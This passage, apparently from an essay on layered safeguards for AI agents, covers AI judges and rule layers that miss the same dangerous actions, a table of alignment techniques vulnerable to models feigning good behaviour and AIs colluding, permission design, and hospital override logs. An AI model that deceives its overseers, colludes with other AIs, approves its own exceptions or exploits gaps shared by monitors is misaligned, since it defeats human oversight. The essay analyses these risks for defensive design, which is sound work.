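Four judges from two companies gave less protection than two independent layers would. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang also tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of his three collections of examples, and its failures overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as theirs did with one another. This looks like Eckhardt and Lee's effect, with the same actions being hard for different language models to judge. But Yang could not determine how much of the overlap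 was due to difficulty, because his estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how he measured it.

He also found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught a few that three judges had all missed.

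#### How far can we trust these results?

The split between the two kinds of pair seems fairly solid for these examples. It reappeared when Yang collected the judges' verdicts again with the model versions fixed, which was a useful check because Anthropic's service had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for one version of Opus with another version in the main collection. The claim that rules and judges are independent is much weaker, and Yang does not make it. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed the test he had set for evidence of independence. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a mild tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. There were so few joint misses that a real connection could have gone undetected.

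The tests also favoured the rules, because Yang built the software they belong to, tuned them on one of his three collections, and added rules after seeing failures on another. On the third collection, which covered areas the rules were not written for, such as cloud accounts and databases, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if their errors were fully independent.

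He then tried 558 risky scripts from another research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and each of the three judges he ran missed at least 336. On these scripts, each pairing of the rules with a judge was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-independence in the main results may therefore depend partly on how well the rules suit the cases.

The results depended heavily on whether referrals to a human counted as catches or misses. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions. When referrals counted as catches, it missed 1.4% and was the most accurate judge, but its miss rate rose to an ordinary 9.8% when they counted as misses. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred most. Which count is right depends on what the human does next, and the study had no human. People readily approve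 agents' requests, so counting every referral as a catch seems generous.

Finally, nobody adapted the actions to get past these checks, but a capable adversary can search for weaknesses that all the layers share.

Yang advises developers to choose layers that work in different ways and then measure the whole stack. His data seem to me to support both steps, but measuring the stack matters more, because the other team's scripts show that different methods can still miss many of the same things.

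### Alignment techniques that fail together

The checks in Yang's study are outside the agent. Developers also use alignment techniques, which try to make the model itself behave well. Several AI companies describe their overall approach as defence in depth. Dung and Mai asked whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions.

The analysis covered seven techniques. Three fit easily into how companies already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly; the same method with an AI giving the ratings (RLAIF); and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would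 explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.

The table gives their judgement of whether each technique is vulnerable to each of seven conditions.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
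|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AIs collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
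| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation take the fewest resources to use, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because both are clearly vulnerable to only one condition in the table, the last. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

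These are reasoned judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion but write elsewhere that the AIs doing its sub-tasks may be prone to both. We also can't calculate a joint miss rate from the table. Two "yes" entries in the same row mean that both techniques could fail under that condition, but they don't show how likely either failure is or whether both would happen on the same occasion.

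Their advice on research priorities is more robust than any single entry. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more frequently, if it fails on different occasions from existing techniques. Yang's figures suggest how large the benefit could be. His second judge missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and the joint miss rate was 5.2%. Replacing that judge with an independent layer that missed 30% would have reduced the joint rate to about 3.2%.

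## How does a permission-based design prevent accidents, and which does it miss?

The rules and AI judges in Yang's study could stop a dangerous action only if they detected the danger. In a permission-based design, the enforcement point blocks any action that nobody has permitted, whether or not anyone has recognised it as dangerous, so it can prevent accidents that the designers never imagined. But it lets through permitted actions that turn out to be harmful.

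### The argument for refusing by default

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for basing access on permission applies just as well to actions. It has four premises:

1. The designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things in it.
2. An allowlist refuses whatever they overlooked, while a blocklist allows it.
3. Mistakes in the rules, or in the program that applies them, tend to have the same effects. A faulty allowlist usually refuses something it should allow, and a faulty blocklist usually allows something it should refuse.
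4. People soon notice a wrong refusal, because it interrupts somebody's work. They may never notice a wrong grant, because in normal use nobody tries the action that the system should have refused.

Most oversights in an allowlist make the system refuse actions it should allow, which does little harm and is soon noticed, whereas oversights in a blocklist leave gaps that may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

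Designers overlook things, and an allowlist blocks whatever they leave out, while a denylist permits it. Mistakes in an allowlist also tend to block access, but not always. An administrator who types the wrong database name into one grants access that nobody intended. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as lessons of experience that serve best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

The claim that people quickly notice wrong refusals holds for everyday actions but not for rare ones. If the team in the database example forgets to let the agent restore a backup, nobody will find out until they need one. And if people complain when permissions are too narrow but not when they are too wide, administrators will keep adding permissions and have little reason to remove any. An allowlist that starts out tight will probably loosen over the years unless someone reviews it.

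The argument also holds only if refusing is safe. That is a reasonable assumption for files, where a refusal usually delays somebody a little, but it isn't true of every autonomous system.

### What makes a refusal reliable?

Refusing by default doesn't stop an action that can take effect without a check. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore called for "complete mediation", which means checking every access to every object, including while a system is starting up, recovering from a fault, shutting down or undergoing maintenance. Engineers are especially likely to use powerful accounts at those times. In the database example, the server may check every command from the agent's own account, but that won't help if the agent can start a recovery script that runs under the administrator's account.

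Programs often store the result of a permission check to save time. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, points out that designers must then decide how a change in authority will reach every stored result. Otherwise an agent could keep using a permission after the administrator had withdrawn it.

An allowlist can also be too long, and one that includes every possible action blocks nothing. The principle of least privilege addresses this by giving a program only the privileges it needs. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so Saltzer expected engineers to have fewer unintended uses to worry about.

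The enforcement point itself may contain errors that cause it to grant permissions wrongly. Normal use seldom reveals these errors, so Saltzer and Schroeder thought someone would have to look for them by inspecting the mechanism line by line. People can do this properly only if the mechanism is small and simple.

Designers can store permissions in access control lists or hand them to programs as capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. In a strict capability system, an agent that holds only a capability for the test database cannot even address a request to the production database.

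Capabilities can be hard to track and withdraw. Saltzer describes CTSS, an MIT system that preceded Multics, in which users shared files through links that worked much like capabilities. Somebody had to change the borrower's directory to withdraw access, and search every directory in the system to find out who could use a file. Multics avoided both problems by using access control lists.

### Permission to move a train

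Railways apply the same logic to moving trains. The EU Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Movement authority* defines a movement authority as permission for a train to travel as far as a stated place, subject to the limits of the line. In the European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary EN* (2019), the train's target speed is zero at the place where the authority ends. A train without an authority may not move unless it has a signal to proceed or an explicit instruction, which may include an instruction to pass the end of its authority.

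Equipment called an interlocking determines whether a route is safe to grant. At the example junction in Mediarail's *Railway signalling, today and tomorrow*, a signal turns green only after the system has checked that three sets of points are locked in position. The signal turns red again as soon as the train passes it, so each permission covers one train. Burns (2016), in *Movement Authorities*, compares issuing such a permission, called a movement authority, to forming a contract between the train and the interlocking. He finds movement authorities in every system that railways use to keep trains apart.

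Some British railways once let trains proceed by default. In the 1870s the Great Northern Railway normally left its signals at "all clear", and a signalman moved them to "danger" when he had a train to protect. During a heavy snowstorm near Abbots Ripton, north of Huntingdon, on 21 January 1876, signalmen set their levers to "danger". Snow and ice on the signal arms and wires stopped the arms from rising fully, and the lamps kept showing white for "all clear". The express from Scotland ran at full speed into a coal train that was reversing into a siding, and a second express then hit the wreckage. The collisions killed thirteen people.

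The inquiry into the Abbots Ripton accident recommended keeping signals normally at danger, so that a stuck signal would be unlikely to show a false "clear". It also called for signals that showed the signalman whether they had worked. Railways adopted danger as the normal position. *Abbots Ripton an anniversary and a connection* quotes L. T. C. Rolt's conclusion that the accident "had a permanent influence on railway practice".

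The accident closely fits Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning. The signals stood at clear for long periods, so railway staff had little opportunity to notice one that had stuck there. A signal stuck at danger stops the next train, so someone soon investigates.

Later signalling extended the principle to electrical faults. A relay, an electrically operated switch, has to receive power before the signal can show green, so a broken wire or a flat battery turns the signal red. But some faults, which railway engineers call wrong-side failures, still leave the equipment in an unsafe state. At Clapham Junction in 1988, a technician left a redundant wire where it could make contact with a relay, and a signal showed green whether or not the track ahead was occupied. Thirty-five people died in the collision that followed.

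Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), suspects that some wrong-side failures go unnoticed. According to ORR's *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2017), signallers at many signal boxes would notice that the equipment had failed to detect a train only if they happened to look at the right part of a display at the right moment. The regulator also lists six places where, since 2005, errors in the data programmed into an interlocking had allowed trains to enter occupied sections of track. None of those errors caused a collision.

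Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. British trains carry equipment meant to stop them if they pass a signal at danger. At Greenford in 2014, a train passed two such signals and the equipment did not apply the brakes. ORR found that the equipment had isolated itself while the driver was preparing the train at Paddington. Older versions do not alert the driver when they are inactive. A permission-based design therefore needs a way to show that its enforcement point is working, because nobody complains when a check stops refusing requests.

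### A worked example

Suppose an agent could carry out 200 types of action, such as reading a file, sending an email or deleting a table, and needs 30 of them for its work. Of the 200 types, 25 can do serious harm. The agent needs 3 of these, which leaves 22 harmful types it does not need.

One team writes a blocklist and foresees 17 of the 22 harmful action types. Its list leaves 8 harmful types open, the 5 the team missed and the 3 that the agent needs. Another team writes an exact allowlist. It doesn't have to identify any harmful actions, because it lists only the 30 types that the agent needs. Three of those are harmful and remain open.

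Now suppose that over time the second team adds 50 types that the agent doesn't need, picked at random from the other 170. On average, these will include

50 × 22/170 ≈ 6.5

harmful types, so about 9.5 are now open. The allowlist has become worse than the blocklist, even though it still permits less than half as many types of action. It lost its advantage after about 39 additions.

| Design | Types of action open | Harmful types open |
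|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 200 | 25 |
| Blocklist that foresees 17 harmful types | 183 | 8 |
| Exact allowlist | 30 | 3 |
| Allowlist with 50 random additions | 80 | About 9.5 |
| The same loose allowlist plus the blocklist | About 75 | About 4.5 |

Real additions to the allowlist wouldn't be random. An administrator may turn down requests that look dangerous, which would make the loose allowlist safer than it is here. But people may be most eager to get permission for powerful actions, because those save the most work, and the list would then be more dangerous. Either way, a team can't assume it is well protected because its software blocks unlisted actions by default. It needs to know how much its list permits beyond what the agent needs.

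The exact allowlist also has an advantage when the system changes. Suppose a software update adds 20 new types of action, 2 of them harmful, and the agent needs none of them. The blocklist now allows 10 harmful types until somebody updates it, while the exact allowlist still allows 3.

These figures count types of action, not how often the agent uses each one. The 3 harmful types it needs could easily cause more accidents than the other 22 combined if it uses them every day.

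### Accidents within the permissions

An agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones, such as a user's whole drive when the user wanted it to clear one folder. The obvious remedy is to limit an action's arguments, the details of a command such as which file it applies to. Multics did some of this by granting permission to read a file separately from permission to change it.

Permissions for payments need to limit the amount as well as the recipient. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a purchasing agent that may approve invoices only from registered suppliers and only up to $50,000, and needs a human's approval above $10,000. When the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, the software discards the proposal and notifies a person. The article is about attackers who deceive agents, but the same limit would stop an accidental overpayment of that size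 caused by a misplaced decimal point. It wouldn't stop the agent from paying a $5,000 invoice twice.

Such a check requires the agent to submit its proposal as a structured command, with separate fields for the supplier and the amount. If the agent wrote an ordinary sentence, another language model would have to interpret it, and the check would be only as reliable as that interpretation. O'Reilly's article also recommends comparing the amount with the balance in the company's own records, because the figure in an email may be wrong.

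A permission-based design can miss accidents caused by a sequence of actions that are each permitted. Suppose an agent may make a backup at any time, and the system keeps only the ten most recent copies. If the data becomes corrupted and the agent, trying to be careful, makes ten backups in a row, it replaces every good copy with a corrupted one.

A rule that forbids the system from deleting any backup less than 30 days old would have prevented this. Other sequences need limits on how often an action may happen or on the total over a day. To apply such limits, the enforcement point must record earlier actions, which makes it larger and harder to inspect.

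Sometimes an agent causes harm by sending information to the wrong recipient. It may have good reason to read a user's medical notes and to message a restaurant's booking service, but it shouldn't send the notes to the restaurant. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, point out that rules about whom an agent may contact can't stop it from telling an approved recipient too much. They focus mainly on privacy and attacks, but also cover agents that overshare without being attacked.

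Tran and colleagues propose that an agent should be unable to send data anywhere by default. Each task would give it narrow capabilities that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose. An administrator could revoke these capabilities. An enforcement point would check the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels whenever data moved. This is a reference design, and it leaves open how finely capabilities should divide private information. The design also depends on someone labelling the data correctly.

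A program that acts for somebody else while holding authority of its own can become a **confused deputy**, using that authority for a purpose nobody intended. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The company wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in its own home directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

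A customer who typed the wrong name could have done the same damage as the "crime" Hardy describes. The operating system checked the action and applied its rules correctly, but it could not detect that the compiler was using Tymshare's authority to carry out a customer's request. An agent that starts a recovery script with administrator rights could cause an accident in the same way.

Hardy shows why a simple extra check would not have been enough. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories. It could not refuse only the billing file, because the directory held other sensitive files, and engineers would have had to update the compiler whenever someone added another. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

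He proposed using capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. Because the customer had no capability for the billing file, they could not pass one to the compiler. The compiler would have to specify which capability to use for each write, so it could not confuse its own authority with the customer's.

This solution is elegant and I find the argument for it convincing, but Hardy was not neutral, because he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system was built on capabilities. He says that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, but gives no measurements. Capabilities can't help when a customer has legitimate access to two files and supplies the wrong one.

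**Outdated permissions.** Hardy notes that the code for writing the compiler's debugging output was originally correct. It became dangerous when Tymshare later gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. A permission can also become dangerous when nothing in the system has changed. According to O'Reilly's article, security researchers found in 2025 that an allowlist at Salesforce, a business software company, still included an expired web domain. Salesforce's software continued to trust the domain even though somebody else could acquire it.

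Time limits reduce this risk. An administrator can grant access for one job or one hour, and the access then expires even if nobody remembers to revoke it. A team can also review its standing permissions and delete those that nobody uses, though it should be careful with permissions that exist for emergencies.

Ending a permission while someone is using it can cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that letting a user finish may be unacceptable, but that suddenly withdrawing access may severely disrupt their work. If an agent's access expires halfway through a change to a database's structure, this could leave the database unusable. ERA's *Revocation of movement authority* defines a railway procedure for cancelling permission that a train already holds, but a moving train still needs enough room to stop.

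### When refusing is dangerous

Engineers who use STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular context. The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The brakes do not come on after landing |
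| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The brakes come on during a normal take-off |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The handbook claims that these four categories are provably complete. A command with the wrong amount or direction counts as one given when it is dangerous. For example, a braking command might be too weak, or might brake unevenly and turn the aircraft.

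A permission check can prevent a system from braking during take-off by refusing the command, but it must still allow braking when the crew abandons the take-off. Limits on amount and timing can prevent some other unsafe commands. But refusing commands cannot make the brakes come on after landing, and a badly designed check could keep them off. Braking may also start too late if the check has to wait for a person's approval, or end too soon if the permission expires.

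Refusal by default works best when the system has a safe state that it can reach by doing nothing. A database usually has one, because the data stays as it was if the server refuses a deletion. A car travelling at 45 mph has no such state, because it keeps moving towards whatever is ahead if the enforcement point refuses to let it brake, steer or accelerate. Uber's software had this problem at Tempe when it held back hard braking.

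Designers of permission-based systems have to permit at least one fallback action that leads to safety and make sure it is always available. A car's fallback might be to slow down and stop at the side of the road. But no single fallback suits every situation, since stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. The designers have to choose a fallback for each situation in advance, and they may overlook some situations, just as people who write a blocklist overlook some harmful actions.

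A safe state may not stay safe for long. When signalling equipment fails, trains stop, which controls the immediate risk. But passengers need to travel, so railways switch to "degraded working", in which staff follow special procedures to get trains moving again. ORR considers this inherently less reliable because it depends on people following the procedures and communicating well, with few engineering controls to protect them. It therefore favours monitoring equipment remotely so that engineers can repair it before it fails. When an autonomous system refuses an action, the risk also includes whatever people do next to get the work done.

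### The cost of precise permissions

Each of these remedies requires somebody to write more rules. If the team with 30 permitted types of action limits the target, amount, recipient and duration of each, it has 120 decisions to make, some of which it may have to repeat for each context, such as landing and take-off.

More rules also create more chances for mistakes. Hardy recalls that the last time he wrote down Tymshare's conditions for letting a program open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new clause that permitted something created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke other legitimate programs.

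The designers of Multics also found strict permissions burdensome. Sometimes everyone on a project except one person was supposed to have access to a file. A pure allowlist would have required the owner to name all the other members, so Multics let the owner add an entry that denied access to that one person. Saltzer admits that this broke the designers' own principle and risked undetected errors, but says they wanted to avoid a "clumsy alternative".

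An early version of Multics attached a shared set of permissions to every file in a directory, but changing that set could affect different files in different ways. This led to frequent mistakes, so the designers gave up some flexibility for a simpler system that copied a standard list of permissions to each new file. Saltzer also warns against leaving too many decisions to one administrator, because users who have to wait for that person start finding ways to manage without them.

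Specifying permissions is harder still for a general-purpose agent. O'Reilly's article gives the example of a coding agent that, in one session, summarises a file, writes a program, runs it and queries company data. Nobody listed those tasks in advance, and a fixed set of permissions that covered all of them would be far too broad for most of them. The article proposes granting access for each action as it arises, but somebody must still write the rules for granting it. It also says that some decisions, such as whether an email is fraudulent, can't be reduced to a rule. For those, it recommends making the consequences reversible and asking a person to review the most serious cases.

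A team with limited time can concentrate on the actions that could do the most damage. In the example with 200 types of action, it could write detailed limits for only the 3 harmful types that the agent needs, which would take 12 decisions instead of 120. Recognising which 3 of the 30 types the agent needs are harmful takes some of the foresight required to write a blocklist, but for far fewer types of action. The team could still miss a sequence of steps that each seem harmless, such as making ten backups in a row.

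## What happens when people are allowed to make logged exceptions?

Even carefully written permissions will eventually fail to cover something that somebody has a good reason to do, such as deleting corrupted records from production in the database example. If there is no proper way to get permission, people tend to improvise. They borrow a colleague's password, or an administrator gives the agent wider permissions for the afternoon and forgets to revoke them. A logged exception lets the work go ahead without widening the standing permissions.

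Hospitals particularly need exceptions, because refusing a doctor access to a record can harm the patient. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (Røstad, 2009) explains that care is often too unpredictable to fit strict rules, so clinicians need a way past them in an emergency. Most safety-critical systems refuse when in doubt, but Røstad's view is that health care has to allow access, as reported in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Hospital logs therefore offer a good deal of evidence about what people do when they can override a refusal.

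### What makes an exception deliberate?

An exception is deliberate if an identifiable person has considered the specific action and accepted responsibility for it. Six conditions make this more likely, and the table shows how they apply to the corrupted records.

| Condition | In the database example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named authority | The engineer in charge of the production database approves the deletion | Nobody has to answer for the decision |
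| A stated reason | "Monday's import created 412 duplicate orders" | A reviewer can't tell a good exception from a bad one |
| A narrow scope | The agent may delete those 412 records and nothing else | One exception opens the whole database |
| An expiry | The access ends after an hour | The exception becomes a standing permission |
| A record the actor cannot alter | The database server writes the log, and the agent has no rights to change it | A faulty or dishonest actor can remove the evidence |
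| A later review | Another engineer reads the entry that week | Nobody notices a bad exception, or a gap in the rules |

Someone other than the acting agent should approve exceptions. An agent that could approve its own would in effect already have every permission it might ask for, and would only have to log each exception.

Exceptions vary widely in scope. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a specification for hospital software, gives four examples of emergency access: one entry, such as a laboratory result; one patient; several patients during one login session; and all users at a site at once. A reviewer can tell almost exactly what someone saw from a log entry for one laboratory result, but very little from an entry for the whole site. Some programming languages similarly require programmers to mark the lines where they switch off a safety check.

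### Approval first or review afterwards

Saltzer and Schroeder's "prescript" puts human judgement before the action. They suggested that when an administrator tried to change someone else's access, the computer could log the administrator's name, impose a cooling-off period, wait until a second person requested the same change, or wait for a signal from a designated authority. They knew of no computer system that had tried this.

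They were more doubtful about recording a breach instead of preventing it. They compared this approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can still get in but the damage will show. A breach of a computer system usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase the record of it. This objection carries less weight for accidents, because a person who makes an honest mistake has little reason to tamper with the log, though the log still doesn't repair the harm.

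Dean Povey's *Optimistic Security* (1999) describes a scheme that assumes most people who exceed their permissions have a good reason. The scheme lets them go ahead, and administrators later review what they did and reverse anything unjustified. The system therefore has to limit people to actions that it can undo, identify whoever acted, and deter abuse.

Optimistic security suits actions that can be reversed, such as editing a shared document that keeps its old versions, but not irreversible ones, such as deleting a database that has no backup. *Compliance Costs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that groups in which anyone may act unless somebody objects cope badly with severe, irreversible risks, and develop permission rules when they have to face them. For an autonomous system, it seems reasonable to review reversible exceptions afterwards and to require approval in advance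 for the rest.

Hospital staff often can't wait for approval to open a patient's record, even though reading it can't be undone. Hospitals therefore use **break-the-glass access**, named after the glass people break to set off a fire alarm. In a typical version, a clinician who tries to open a restricted record sees a warning, gives a reason and gets in at once. The system logs the access so that somebody can check it later.

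This arrangement relies on the clinician caring about the consequences of misuse. An AI agent has no job or professional licence to lose, so the prospect of a later review may not restrain it. The review can still help the people who manage the agent, but only after the agent has acted.

### What hospitals found

The hospital studies are about privacy, mainly the risk that staff will read records out of curiosity. That is deliberate misuse, so we can't use the findings to estimate how often exceptions cause accidents. The studies do show how often people use an override, what reasons they give, and whether anyone checks.

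*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that they were no longer really exceptions. Nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

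Hystad reports figures from Røstad's 2009 study of eight hospitals in central Norway. The hospitals' software had an emergency override and an ordinary one for legitimate work that the access rules had failed to anticipate. The ordinary override had become a normal way to open a record. In one month, staff used it 54,096 times, which was 17% of all the times they opened a record. They used the emergency override only 67 times.

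In spring 2014, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested the patient record systems in four departments at each of four hospital trusts. According to its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, all the systems accepted any word or single character as the reason for an override. Staff said the ready-made reasons didn't suit their work. All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative. At the trust in northern Norway, one person's ordinary override also opened the record to other employees for 24 hours. In two trusts, staff had lent each other passwords, so the name in the log might have been wrong. Between them, the trusts failed at least four of the six conditions: the named authority, the stated reason, the narrow scope and the later review.

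The most detailed figures come from São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists read genetic information, so in May 2009 the hospital introduced break-the-glass access to its genetic reports. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues analysed the log up to December 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses to Genetic Reports*.

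People outside the authorised group tried to open a genetic report 5,608 times. After seeing a warning, they went ahead 3,071 times (55%) and gave up 2,537 times (45%). Before the system showed this warning, all 842 such attempts in the log had succeeded.

The 45% may overstate how many people changed their minds because of the warning. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of clicking the button for people who didn't want to see the report. Some may have thought the warning was a fault. The three people who used the override most also abandoned many attempts, and Ferreira and colleagues suspected they had tried several times before accepting that they had to click through.

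The stated reasons were not very useful for catching misuse. In 40% of the 3,071 overrides, users chose the preset reason that the matter was urgent, and in 27% they chose the one saying that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. One of the three heaviest users chose the second reason all 131 times, and another typed 124 times that they had asked for the patient's test. Both may have been telling the truth, but a reviewer would learn nothing new after the first few entries.

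### How much reviewing does this take?

Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 actions a day, 2% of them need an exception, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each exception. The 200 exceptions take ten hours to review, more than one person's working day. If only 0.2% need one, the 20 exceptions take one hour. The table applies the same review time to the Norwegian figures.

| Exceptions | Number | Time to review them all |
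|---|---|---|
| 2% of 10,000 actions, in a day | 200 | 10 hours |
| 0.2% of 10,000 actions, in a day | 20 | 1 hour |
| Ordinary overrides at eight hospitals, in a month | 54,096 | About 2,700 hours |
| Emergency overrides at the same hospitals, in a month | 67 | About 3.4 hours |

Each hospital would have needed about two full-time reviewers for the ordinary overrides, but one person could have reviewed all eight hospitals' emergency overrides in a morning. Norway's code of practice requires hospitals to follow up each use of emergency access. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis that simulated the problem, found that auditing every override would be unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

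If the team with 200 exceptions a day can spare only an hour, it can review 20 of them at random. The reviewer then has a 10% chance of seeing any particular bad exception. But if somebody makes the same mistake 22 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%.

Random checks can work well for finding bad habits but are a poor way to find a single disastrous exception. A team should therefore review every exception of the kinds that could do serious harm.

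Software can also choose which log entries people should read. Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system logged more than 4 million accesses to records in one week. It proposes having software search for an explanation of each access, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, so that reviewers can concentrate on the unexplained ones. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), this method explained over 94% of accesses. That is a large reduction, but if 6% of 4 million accesses were unexplained, reviewers would still have 240,000 to check each week.

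Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that narrowed the list much further. The software scored about 7.3 million accesses against patterns that might indicate snooping. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. Reviewing 150 entries at three minutes each takes seven and a half hours, which is manageable. But a high score only marks an access as unusual, and the pilot's figures don't show how many improper accesses scored low.

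In *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (2018), Stark, Gewald and colleagues classified more than 60,000 transactions at a German university medical centre as plausible or questionable. The hospital's data protection officer could then examine the questionable ones instead of a random sample.

*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) used the break-the-glass log of the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital, to build a profile of each user and compare it with those of similar colleagues. Experts at the hospital found the profiles easy to understand and helpful for investigating suspicious behaviour. This method can reveal someone who uses the override differently from their colleagues, but if a whole department uses it carelessly, nobody there will stand out.

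### How exceptions become routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can come to accept departures from its own safety standard. People depart from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. She called this process the **normalisation of deviance**.

Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close these joints, and the original design did not allow for gas reaching and damaging them. When engineers found such damage after earlier flights, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their decision. The next shuttle flew safely, which made similar damage easier to accept.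 Vaughan argued that the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, not knowingly breaking them.

NASA's launch waivers before the Challenger accident resembled logged exceptions. In 1985 NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it for six flights in a row. Each waiver had a named authority and a record, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

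A run of harmless exceptions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an exception has a 1% chance of causing an accident each time, people have about a 60% chance of making it 50 times without an accident (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). By then, most of them would probably regard it as safe.

Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, where a third of the people who used the override most did not consciously choose which reason to give. Of 17 employees interviewed who used it often, about half found it irritating and the other half thought people got used to it. Approving prompts from AI agents can become a habit in the same way.

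One remedy is to make repeated exceptions visible. If an engineer approves the same exception for the tenth time, the system could show the previous nine and send the request to somebody more senior. That person should ask whether the rule or the practice is wrong, since a tenth approval on the same grounds adds very little.

### The permits at Piper Alpha

An accurate record can also fail to prevent an accident. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The platform used a permit-to-work system, in which each maintenance job needed a written permit. Operators were supposed to check the permits before restarting any equipment.

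Two permits that day were for work on the same pump. One was for an overhaul, which had not begun. The other was for work on the pump's safety valve, which contractors had removed and replaced with a metal cover. They could not finish that evening, so they suspended the permit until the next day.

That night a second pump stopped and would not restart. The operators knew about the overhaul permit and thought they could bring the first pump back into service, but they did not know that its safety valve was missing. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the cover had probably leaked when they started the pump, and that the escaping gas had exploded.

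The valve permit existed, but no procedure brought it to the attention of the people who needed it. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and no cross-reference linked the two permits for the pump. The outgoing shift didn't mention the valve at the handover. Cullen also found that staff had habitually departed from the written permit procedure, so the failure was partly another case of normalised deviance.

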